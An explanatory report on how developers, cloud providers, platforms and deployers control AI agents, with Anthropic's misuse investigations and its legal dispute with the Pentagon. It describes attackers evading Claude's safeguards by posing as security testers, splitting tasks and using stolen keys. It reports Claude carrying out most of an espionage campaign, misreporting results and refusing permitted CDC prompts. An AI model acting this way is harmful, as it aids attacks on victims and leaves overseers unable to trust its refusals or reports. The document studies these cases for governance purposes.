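# Who controls what deployed AI agents may do: model developers, platform owners and the companies that use them

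## The companies between a model and its actions

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code, using websites or spending money, while a person checks on it only occasionally. It is built around an AI model, usually a large language model, which produces text. Ordinary software around the model turns some of that text into actions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) likens language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. Operator could order groceries and book flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser.

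A business that uses an AI agent typically rents the model from a second company, accesses it through a third company's data centres, and sends the agent to websites and payment systems owned by others. Each of these companies can set rules for what agents may do, and each has its own ways of enforcing them. When the rules conflict, which company prevails depends partly on contracts and law, and partly on who can see what the agent is doing and who can stop it.

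### The positions in the chain

The model developer, or lab, is the company that trains the model. Well-known developers include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Training produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Some developers sell access over the internet to hosted models, whose weights stay on the developer's own servers or a cloud company's. Others publish the weights of their models, called open-weight models, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them. Developers also write usage policies, which are contractual rules on what customers may use their models for.

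A cloud provider rents out computing power and often sells access to models that other companies trained. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this access through a service called Bedrock, and Microsoft and Google have equivalents. An app platform, such as an app store, online marketplace or messaging app, controls access to users or to a service. A payment network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries payments between the buyer's bank and the seller's. "Platform owner" here means any company whose cloud, operating system, app platform or payment network an agent must use. The deployer is the business or public body that puts an agent to work and gives it accounts, data and permissions.

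According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU's AI Act divides duties among providers of general-purpose models, providers of the AI systems built on them, and deployers. This covers the companies that build and use an agent, but gives no distinct role to the marketplace or card network on which the agent acts. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues list more parties: the company that trains the model, the one that runs it, the one that builds an application around it, the suppliers of its tools, and the user who gives it instructions. They argue that this arrangement lacks the single principal controlling a single agent that American agency law presumes, because control is spread across weights, instructions, tools and safety filters that the user can neither inspect nor change.

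### One purchase, step by step

Suppose an employee at a testing laboratory asks its AI purchasing agent to get forty boxes of nitrile gloves and two litres of cleaning solvent for under $600 by Friday.

The laboratory, as the deployer, knows who sent the request and why, and it can log each step the agent takes. It can also withhold the company card, cap the agent's spending or require a manager to approve each order. Larger businesses do this with control planes, software that registers agents and checks their actions against rules. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing system Drupal, gives the example of a model that writes a database command. Whether the command runs depends on the tools and permissions that people have given the agent. The laboratory cannot know how the developer trained the model, or why the model favours one supplier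 over another.

Next, the agent's software sends the model the employee's request and a list of tools, such as one that searches a catalogue and one that places an order. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, the model "never runs anything on its own". It returns the name of a tool and the details to fill in. The laboratory's own code then runs the search and sends back the results. The model returns the next step, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer, reaches a limit or refuses. However, when a customer turns on Anthropic's web search or code execution, Anthropic runs those operations on its own servers.

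The developer of a hosted model can see the text that enters and leaves the model and can refuse to continue, but it cannot check that the laboratory exists, that the catalogue results are genuine or that the order went through. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit. The model's vendor has a record of each call and the account behind it, but it cannot see the agent's outside actions, its tools, or anything the operator did to the text before sending it. A dishonest operator can therefore remove incriminating details before the vendor sees the text.

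If the laboratory reaches the model through a cloud provider, the developer may see even less. AWS states in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that it runs models in accounts their developers cannot enter, and that it does not pass customers' inputs and outputs to the developers. It made an exception in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. AWS blocked requests to the model unless the customer had agreed to let it share data with Anthropic. Under the later terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers. AWS may have people review what its automated classifiers flag, but it does not share the retained text with Anthropic. It can also suspend a customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock. Like the developer, AWS cannot see what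 happens on a marketplace that another company runs.

The agent now logs in to the marketplace with the laboratory's account. The marketplace can see the account, the network address, the pages visited and the contents of the basket. It can cancel the order, demand proof that a human is present, or close the account. But it may not know that software is operating the account, and it cannot see the employee's message or the model that handled it.

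That gap matters most when the visitor is hostile. In 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. According to Chocron and colleagues, nobody could attribute the attack until the two companies connected their investigations, because nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI as the source. They propose planting a distinctive signal, such as an unusual reference code, in material the agent will read, then asking the model's vendor to search its logs for that signal within a narrow time window. This method requires a vendor that keeps logs and cooperates, so it cannot trace an agent whose operator runs an open-weight model on private machines.

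The last step is the card payment. The payment network and the buyer's and seller's banks see a card number, a merchant, an amount and a time, and they can decline the payment within seconds. They usually cannot tell whether the buyer is getting gloves or solvent, and they never see the instruction that began the purchase.

The company that deploys an agent has by far the most complete view of what the agent does. This is reassuring if the danger is an agent that makes mistakes, but it doesn't help if the deployer is the wrongdoer, because everyone else must then judge from partial information.

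### Four kinds of power

The companies between a model and its actions can shape the model in training, monitor its use, block a single action, or cut off an account. A company may have only one of these powers.

The developer is mainly responsible for shaping a model's behavior. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes training a model to refuse harmful requests, or suppressing its dangerous abilities so that it cannot answer them. These changes are made in the model's weights, so they remain in place wherever the model is hosted. A model that has learned to refuse a request on its developer's own service should also refuse it on Bedrock or Microsoft's cloud, even if no one there knows who the customer is. The paper notes that someone who has the weights may be able to get around many of these measures. Developers of hosted models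 therefore guard the weights against theft, a protection that developers give up if they publish their weights.

Developers also have to train a model before they know where it will be used. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that some risks appear only once a model is inside a particular agent, with its own tools and surroundings. Their example is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a small office shop, choosing and ordering the stock. After a poor first attempt, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, where the users were different, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

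Companies watch for abuse by keeping records of use and searching them. Anthropic made 30-day retention of prompts and answers the default for the models it considers most capable, on every platform that sells them, including rival clouds. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company waived the rule for eligible businesses less than three months after introducing it, following customer complaints.

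The narrowest power is to refuse one action without stopping the rest of the work. A developer can do this through the model's training or through a separate filter. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but that Fable has additional safeguards. With these safeguards, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the service can block a query about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry and route it to a weaker model, which by Anthropic's count happened in under 5 percent of sessions. Unlike a trained refusal, this kind of filter works only if whoever hosts the model runs it. Other companies can also refuse single actions. The laboratory can deny the agent permission to order solvent, the marketplace can cancel the order, and the bank can decline the charge.

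Cutting off an account is the bluntest of the four. It doesn't require the company to understand any particular action, and it stops good uses along with bad ones. It also applies only to that company's service. A customer banned from Anthropic's own service might still open an account with a cloud provider that sells the same model. AWS reserves the right to suspend customers who break a model developer's terms, but AWS makes that decision, on evidence the developer may never see. A ban extends to other companies only if the companies share names or bind one another by contract. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model needs no account to use it, but may still have one that a marketplace or bank can close.

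### Companies that hold several positions

Google, Amazon and Microsoft each occupy several places in the chain. Google trains the Gemini models, sells other developers' models through its cloud, and controls the Android operating system and its app store. Amazon runs a marketplace and the AWS cloud, and trains its own models. Microsoft owns Windows and a large cloud, sells AI assistants to businesses, and trains models. In the laboratory's purchase, Amazon could host the model, own the marketplace and sell the gloves.

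Holding several positions makes a company's motives harder to judge, even when promises to customers keep it from combining what it learns in each. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* describes this conflict of interest in markets that predate agents. A dominant platform that also sells its own goods competes with the businesses that depend on it, and can use its position against them. A marketplace owner with its own shopping agent has the same incentive to act against a rival's agent. It may cite security when it blocks the rival, and that may well be the reason, but the block also removes a competitor.

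### Kraakman's test for a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a company that can prevent other people's misconduct by withholding a service they need. The idea has a long history in law. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise accountants, lawyers and others who could have stopped a wrong by declining to cooperate, though they neither committed it nor stood to gain most from it. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions and carries them over to the internet. In plain words, with an everyday example for each, they are:

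1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter it. A swindler who sells shares in a sham company and plans to be abroad before anyone sues has little to fear from a fine.
2. Private gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in. An accountant who objects to a big client's false books may lose the client.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever else the market offers. A pharmacist's refusal to sell morphine without a prescription works because every other pharmacist must refuse as well.
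4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. A shop assistant can check a buyer's age in a few seconds.

Kraakman meant these as conditions for imposing a legal duty. Many of the companies around an agent act without such a duty, and for them the conditions about reliability and cost matter most, because they help determine whether a company could stop the misconduct at all. In the laboratory's purchase, the card network does fairly well on reliability, since buyers have only a handful of networks to choose from, but badly on detection, since it cannot see what is being bought. The model developer is better placed to detect misconduct because it can read the request, but it is less reliable because a customer it refuses may find another developer or download an open-weight model. Incentives become a pressing concern when a company ought to refuse a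 customer that pays it well.

Gatekeepers also differ in what they do. In Zittrain's summary of Kraakman, a whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone watches and influences a client through a long, close relationship. A company that bans an account is acting as a bouncer. An honest deployer comes closest to a chaperone, because it has logs and a say over every permission.

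*Multiple Gatekeepers* extends the theory to securities fraud, where several firms each provide part of a service and each firm's ability to deter fraud depends on the others. It proposes reforms that would compel them to cooperate. The Hugging Face intrusion showed that agents raise a similar problem. The victim had the evidence of the attack and OpenAI had the evidence of its source, but neither set of evidence was enough on its own.

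Refusals can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Kraakman did consider harm to innocent third parties, including the way policing hinders a gatekeeper's ordinary business. But Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that the traditional theory treats the people a gatekeeper can refuse mainly as possible wrongdoers and gives little weight to their rights, such as privacy and free expression. She was writing about companies that control the flow of information, such as search engines and internet providers, so her objection applies more strongly to a messaging service that shuts out an AI assistant than to a bank that declines one payment for solvent.

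## Anthropic monitors and bans misusers of Claude

Because Claude is a hosted model, Anthropic can refuse a request or close the account behind it. It has less of this power when Claude runs on other companies' clouds, and would lose most of it by publishing the model's weights. Its usage policy forbids customers from using Claude to design weapons, monitor people without their consent or run networks of fake social media accounts, among other things. A separate policy bars users in unsupported countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

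### From a request to a ban

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests and also runs classifiers, which are automated filters that flag text likely to break a rule. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study, describes filters on the company's most capable models that block requests for things like ransomware as they arrive. Security professionals whose work resembles an attack can apply to a verification programme.

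Human investigators handle cases the filters cannot settle. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, which outlines the team's methods, leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. The investigators work out what the user was doing and, if possible, who the user is. They ban the accounts, pass their findings to the people who build the filters, and share some findings with governments and other companies.

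One case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, went through all of these steps. In May a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The research might also help people design vaccines, but it was planned at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated even though the classifier had blocked every exchange. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not sell it. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relay networks, and told governments and the other affected labs. The operator returned within days, then changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' models that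 were less likely to refuse.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the *New York Times* that the company did not know whether anyone meant to build a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

Claude's own refusals were inconsistent. An Iranian user who was building spying tools made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards worked less well once the user split the work into small pieces across later sessions. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to write a report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest, but when the user tried again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as people to control. A different Chinese security office used Claude across many sessions without any intervention.

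### What had happened before the bans

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

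Anthropic eventually detected the attackers because their activity was so persistent. It spent the next ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. It gives no start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the attackers had been active. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It also found signs that the group had already given other teams lasting access that closing the Claude accounts would not remove.

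A few months earlier, a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The victims included healthcare providers and emergency services, and some demands exceeded $500,000. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), at least 17 organisations may have been affected, and the company responded by starting to build a classifier for this kind of activity.

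The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include hacking, propaganda, weapons software and covert copying of Claude's abilities by rival labs. Anthropic picked them because they were notable or new, so they are not a representative sample. The report gives no date for the first misuse in most of them. The table shows what Anthropic has reported about the two 2025 operations and some of the later ones.

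| Operation | Time before Anthropic stopped it | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Start not given; victims counted over one month | At least 17 organisations potentially affected |
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Start not given | A handful of confirmed intrusions |
| Russian espionage against Ukraine and others | Start not given | Theft of emails from at least two drone-parts makers and of over 300,000 identity records |
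| Affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | About three weeks on one stolen access key; total not given | Theft of over a terabyte of data from one technology provider |
| Lone hacktivist against European political groups | A month, on stolen keys | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Fake dating apps | At least two weeks | At least 25,000 people in conversation with AI personas |
| Bird flu research from an unsupported country | Several weeks | Help with planning and analysis from two weaker models |
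| Russian drone-swarm software | At most three and a half months | Code running on real circuit boards |
| Guided weapons in Yemen | Start not given | One rocket test, apparently a failure |
| Phone surveillance for Mali's intelligence service | Start not given | A working platform covering about 25 million SIM cards |
| Commercial profiling of Iranian and Gulf social media users | Start not given; still a pilot | No known use against real targets |

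Anthropic did best against operations that needed time to find an audience. It can see a campaign being planned with Claude before any posts reach a social network. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, but Anthropic found little sign that real people read them. Anthropic did worse when the user already had an audience. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, spread invented claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. The report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the ban came at least two months after the vote.

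Data theft leaves much less time to intervene. In one of the ShinyHunters intrusions, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. A ban a week later may protect later victims, but only a refusal or an automatic block could have prevented that theft. Bans take even longer when attackers use stolen keys. The hacktivist mixed his requests with those of the keys' rightful owners, so the traffic appeared to come from ordinary customers.

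Some tools that people built with Claude now work without it. The Malian platform runs on models installed on local machines, and Anthropic acknowledges that its ban did not affect the system. The weapons engineers in Yemen had already made a simulation toolkit that works offline.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and investigators identified them. The study covered only some of that year's banned accounts, chosen because Anthropic knew enough about each one to classify the techniques used.

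For each account, the researchers summarised the activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do at each stage of an intrusion. This produced 13,873 observations. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 560 of the 832 (67 percent) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Those 54 had the highest average risk score of any group the researchers compared.

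The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add the three parts instead of multiplying them, so that working malware still gets a substantial score when nobody has found a victim. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. The Chinese espionage group used 30 techniques and scored 100, although several low-risk users used more. The group stood out because it had software that let Claude link the stages of an attack with little human help.

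Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent. Requests for help with building tools became less common, while requests for help with finding accounts inside a network and extracting data automatically became more common. This fits the researchers' view that attackers were giving Claude more of the work during attacks, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The score draws on Anthropic's classifiers, and as these improve, Anthropic will find more dangerous behaviour even if attackers change nothing. The increase is therefore good evidence about the accounts Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, but much weaker evidence about attackers in general.

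A more basic limitation of ban counts is that they don't measure the share of attackers caught. If a developer bans 1,000 attackers in a year, there may have been 1,100 in total, or 20,000. If the figure rises to 1,500 the next year, the cause could be more attackers, better filters or extra investigators. Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and a single account used for research on poxviruses turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen customers.

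Outside tips show that Anthropic's systems miss some misuse, but not how much. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender who had returned to OpenAI's service, and the tip led Anthropic to a Kenyan propaganda operation. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, led Anthropic to another propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. To estimate how much misuse it misses, a developer would need an independent check, such as planting test accounts that imitate attackers and counting how many its staff catch, or having people review a random sample of traffic.

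In a narrower search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served harmful ends. The search could cover only users Anthropic had already connected to those institutions.

### What Google and OpenAI can see

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on a wider range of evidence. Google monitors Gemini and also owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for victims. Google can therefore learn about an attack from the breached network, even if the attacker used another company's model or an open-weight one. Anthropic usually relies on partners, victims and public reporting to learn what happened outside Claude.

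In its summary of the findings, Google describes an attack tool that exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Google believes someone used AI to develop the tool. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks that finding it may have prevented this, though nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Google counters misuse of Gemini itself with much the same measures as Anthropic: training, classifiers and disabled accounts.

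OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Anthropic found the same thing. The fake dating apps used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. Zhipu, a Chinese lab, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

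A strict developer therefore pushes some misusers towards a more permissive one, which is the weakness Kraakman's reliability condition describes. Pushing them away can still be worthwhile if the models they turn to are less capable. Anthropic's filters limited the bird flu researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which the company judged gave far less help than its stronger models would have.

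### Cutting off customers and rivals

Anthropic can also cut off customers who have not misused Claude. In June 2025 it ended most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, the maker of an AI coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

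Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic gave less than five days' notice before cutting the company's access to Claude, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) pointed out that nobody had confirmed OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf, which was still independent as far as the public knew. OpenAI never completed the deal.

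Despite the cut-off, Windsurf's users could still reach the newer Claude Sonnet 4 if they supplied their own access key. But The American Bazaar noted that the competing tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access to the Claude 4 models from launch, while Windsurf had none. By then, Anthropic was selling its own coding tool, Claude Code.

In September 2025 Anthropic widened its regional restrictions to bar companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. It argued that their governments could compel them to share data, and that they might use Claude to help foreign militaries or train competing models. The rule depends on ownership, so it excludes a Chinese firm's Singaporean subsidiary even if the subsidiary would use Claude only for accounting.

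Later events gave some support to the worry about competing models. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train its Qwen models on Claude's reasoning, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the company. Anthropic presents this copying as a safety problem because the copy doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. The copying also directly threatens Anthropic's business, so its safety and commercial motives are hard to separate.

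The regional policy also lets Anthropic ban users when it cannot prove misuse. Two researchers used Claude for work on venoms and toxins that might have led to medicines or weapons. The biology classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Anthropic banned the researchers for using Claude from unsupported countries. Scientists doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule.

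There are good reasons to leave a developer wide discretion over bans. Someone in the middle of an attack should not get a week's notice of a ban, and fully explaining what gave them away would help them avoid detection next time. Much of the evidence is private conversations or tips from other companies. A developer with limited computing capacity also has to choose among customers.

Mohan, however, warned that conduct like Anthropic's would harm many others in the industry. A business that builds its product on Claude can lose access to the model because of a rumour about its next owner. Anthropic writes the rules, gathers the evidence and decides each case, sometimes against a company whose product competes with its own. A wrongly banned customer also has little evidence to cite, because neither the 832-account study nor the September report gives the number of mistaken bans.

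There is a convincing case for banning attackers quickly and in secret, but it hardly applies to Windsurf. Nobody had accused the company of misuse, and giving it a month's notice would not have helped attackers. Scarce capacity is a better excuse, though Kaplan gave the reported takeover as the main reason for cutting Windsurf off. Anthropic could promise notice to customers it cuts off for commercial reasons and still ban attackers immediately.

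## The Pentagon rejects Anthropic's limits on military use

Windsurf could do little when Anthropic cut off its supply of Claude. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had far more leverage. In early 2026 it demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of Claude. When the company refused, the Pentagon banned Claude from its systems and tried to stop its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Two federal courts have since ruled on the Pentagon's actions, with opposite results.

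### Limits that existed only on paper

The fullest public account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. That July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

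The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. Claude Gov lacks the commercial service's blocking filters and only assigns risk scores to prompts. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and it cannot change or shut down a model after delivering it. It could shape each model in training and decline to supply the next one, but otherwise it depended on the Pentagon and its contractors to keep their word.

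### From "any lawful use" to the removal order

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

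Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the ban on lethal autonomous warfare by saying that Claude was not reliable enough for it and that a mistake could have grave consequences. In defense of the surveillance ban, Anthropic argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin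 later observed that this second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering customers' emails.

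On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Negotiations continued despite the designation. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, and extended the ban to defence contracts.

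The announcements alarmed Anthropic's other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted the company about the risk of being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Both laws let the government exclude suppliers whose products could expose its systems to interference. The older law, section 3252 of the military code, followed a breach in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified networks, according to the legal-analysis site Lawfare. The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to exclusions under that act, so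 Anthropic had to sue in two places.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Year enacted | 2011 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious addition of unwanted functions, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious addition of unwanted functions, data extraction, or other manipulation |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
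| Outcome | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin blocked the measures temporarily in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims in August. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts and hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on contract terms in public. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered any less drastic measure. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to boycott the company.

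The Northern District of California left agencies free to end their contracts by lawful means and did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude. It also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the opinion on the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of section 3252 but held that the 2018 law was broader.

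However, the courts also disagreed about free speech, and the difference between the statutes cannot explain that. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, while the D.C. Circuit's majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The timing fits either explanation, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism.

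Other evidence is also divided. Two days before that statement, Hegseth had threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted the term, which supports the D.C. Circuit. But Michael wrote in his memorandum that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press." A contractor's remarks to journalists have little to do with whether its software is safe, so the memorandum is good evidence that the criticism played some part.

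### Training as "manipulation"

The D.C. Circuit's decision depended on the meaning of two verbs in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, gives the dictionary definitions the majority adopted. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow".

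Given those meanings, the majority reasoned that Anthropic controls how Claude behaves by training it, and can use that control to make Claude decline something the Pentagon wants. The majority concluded that the risk of Anthropic doing so is a supply-chain risk. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

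Henderson took "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion by deceptive means, because the law lists it after sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. On the majority's reading, she argued, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable would certainly be "manipulating" its product. The company that replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

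The wording gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, and it wrote "any person" where the older law says "an adversary". But under the majority's definition, every major developer "manipulates" its product, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The definition therefore does little to separate dangerous suppliers from safe ones, and leaves that to the Secretary's judgement. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

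### The missing off switch and the next version

In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The evidence before the Northern District of California supported the company. A deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and to update it Anthropic must train a new model to replace it.

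On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. The government gradually abandoned this claim. A week later Michael discussed only the risk from updates, and the government eventually said that real-time access was not its "true concern".

The D.C. Circuit's majority therefore considered future versions of Claude. Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the judges wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a fair reply to the kill-switch argument, because a military that kept the same model for years would fall behind, and a developer can obstruct a customer without remote access or bad intent. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention,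 the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests malice.

But Anthropic cannot install a new version on the Pentagon's systems on its own. The Pentagon and the cloud providers first test each model on prompts that imitate real work, and the Pentagon then decides when to deploy it. If the tests reveal unwanted refusals, the Pentagon can keep the old version while it looks for another supplier. Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that such testing would miss a hidden flaw.

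A model could pass every test and still refuse an order in a situation nobody had thought to try. Katsas and Rao raised a similar concern at the hearing in May, where Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the same is true of OpenAI's and Google's models, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

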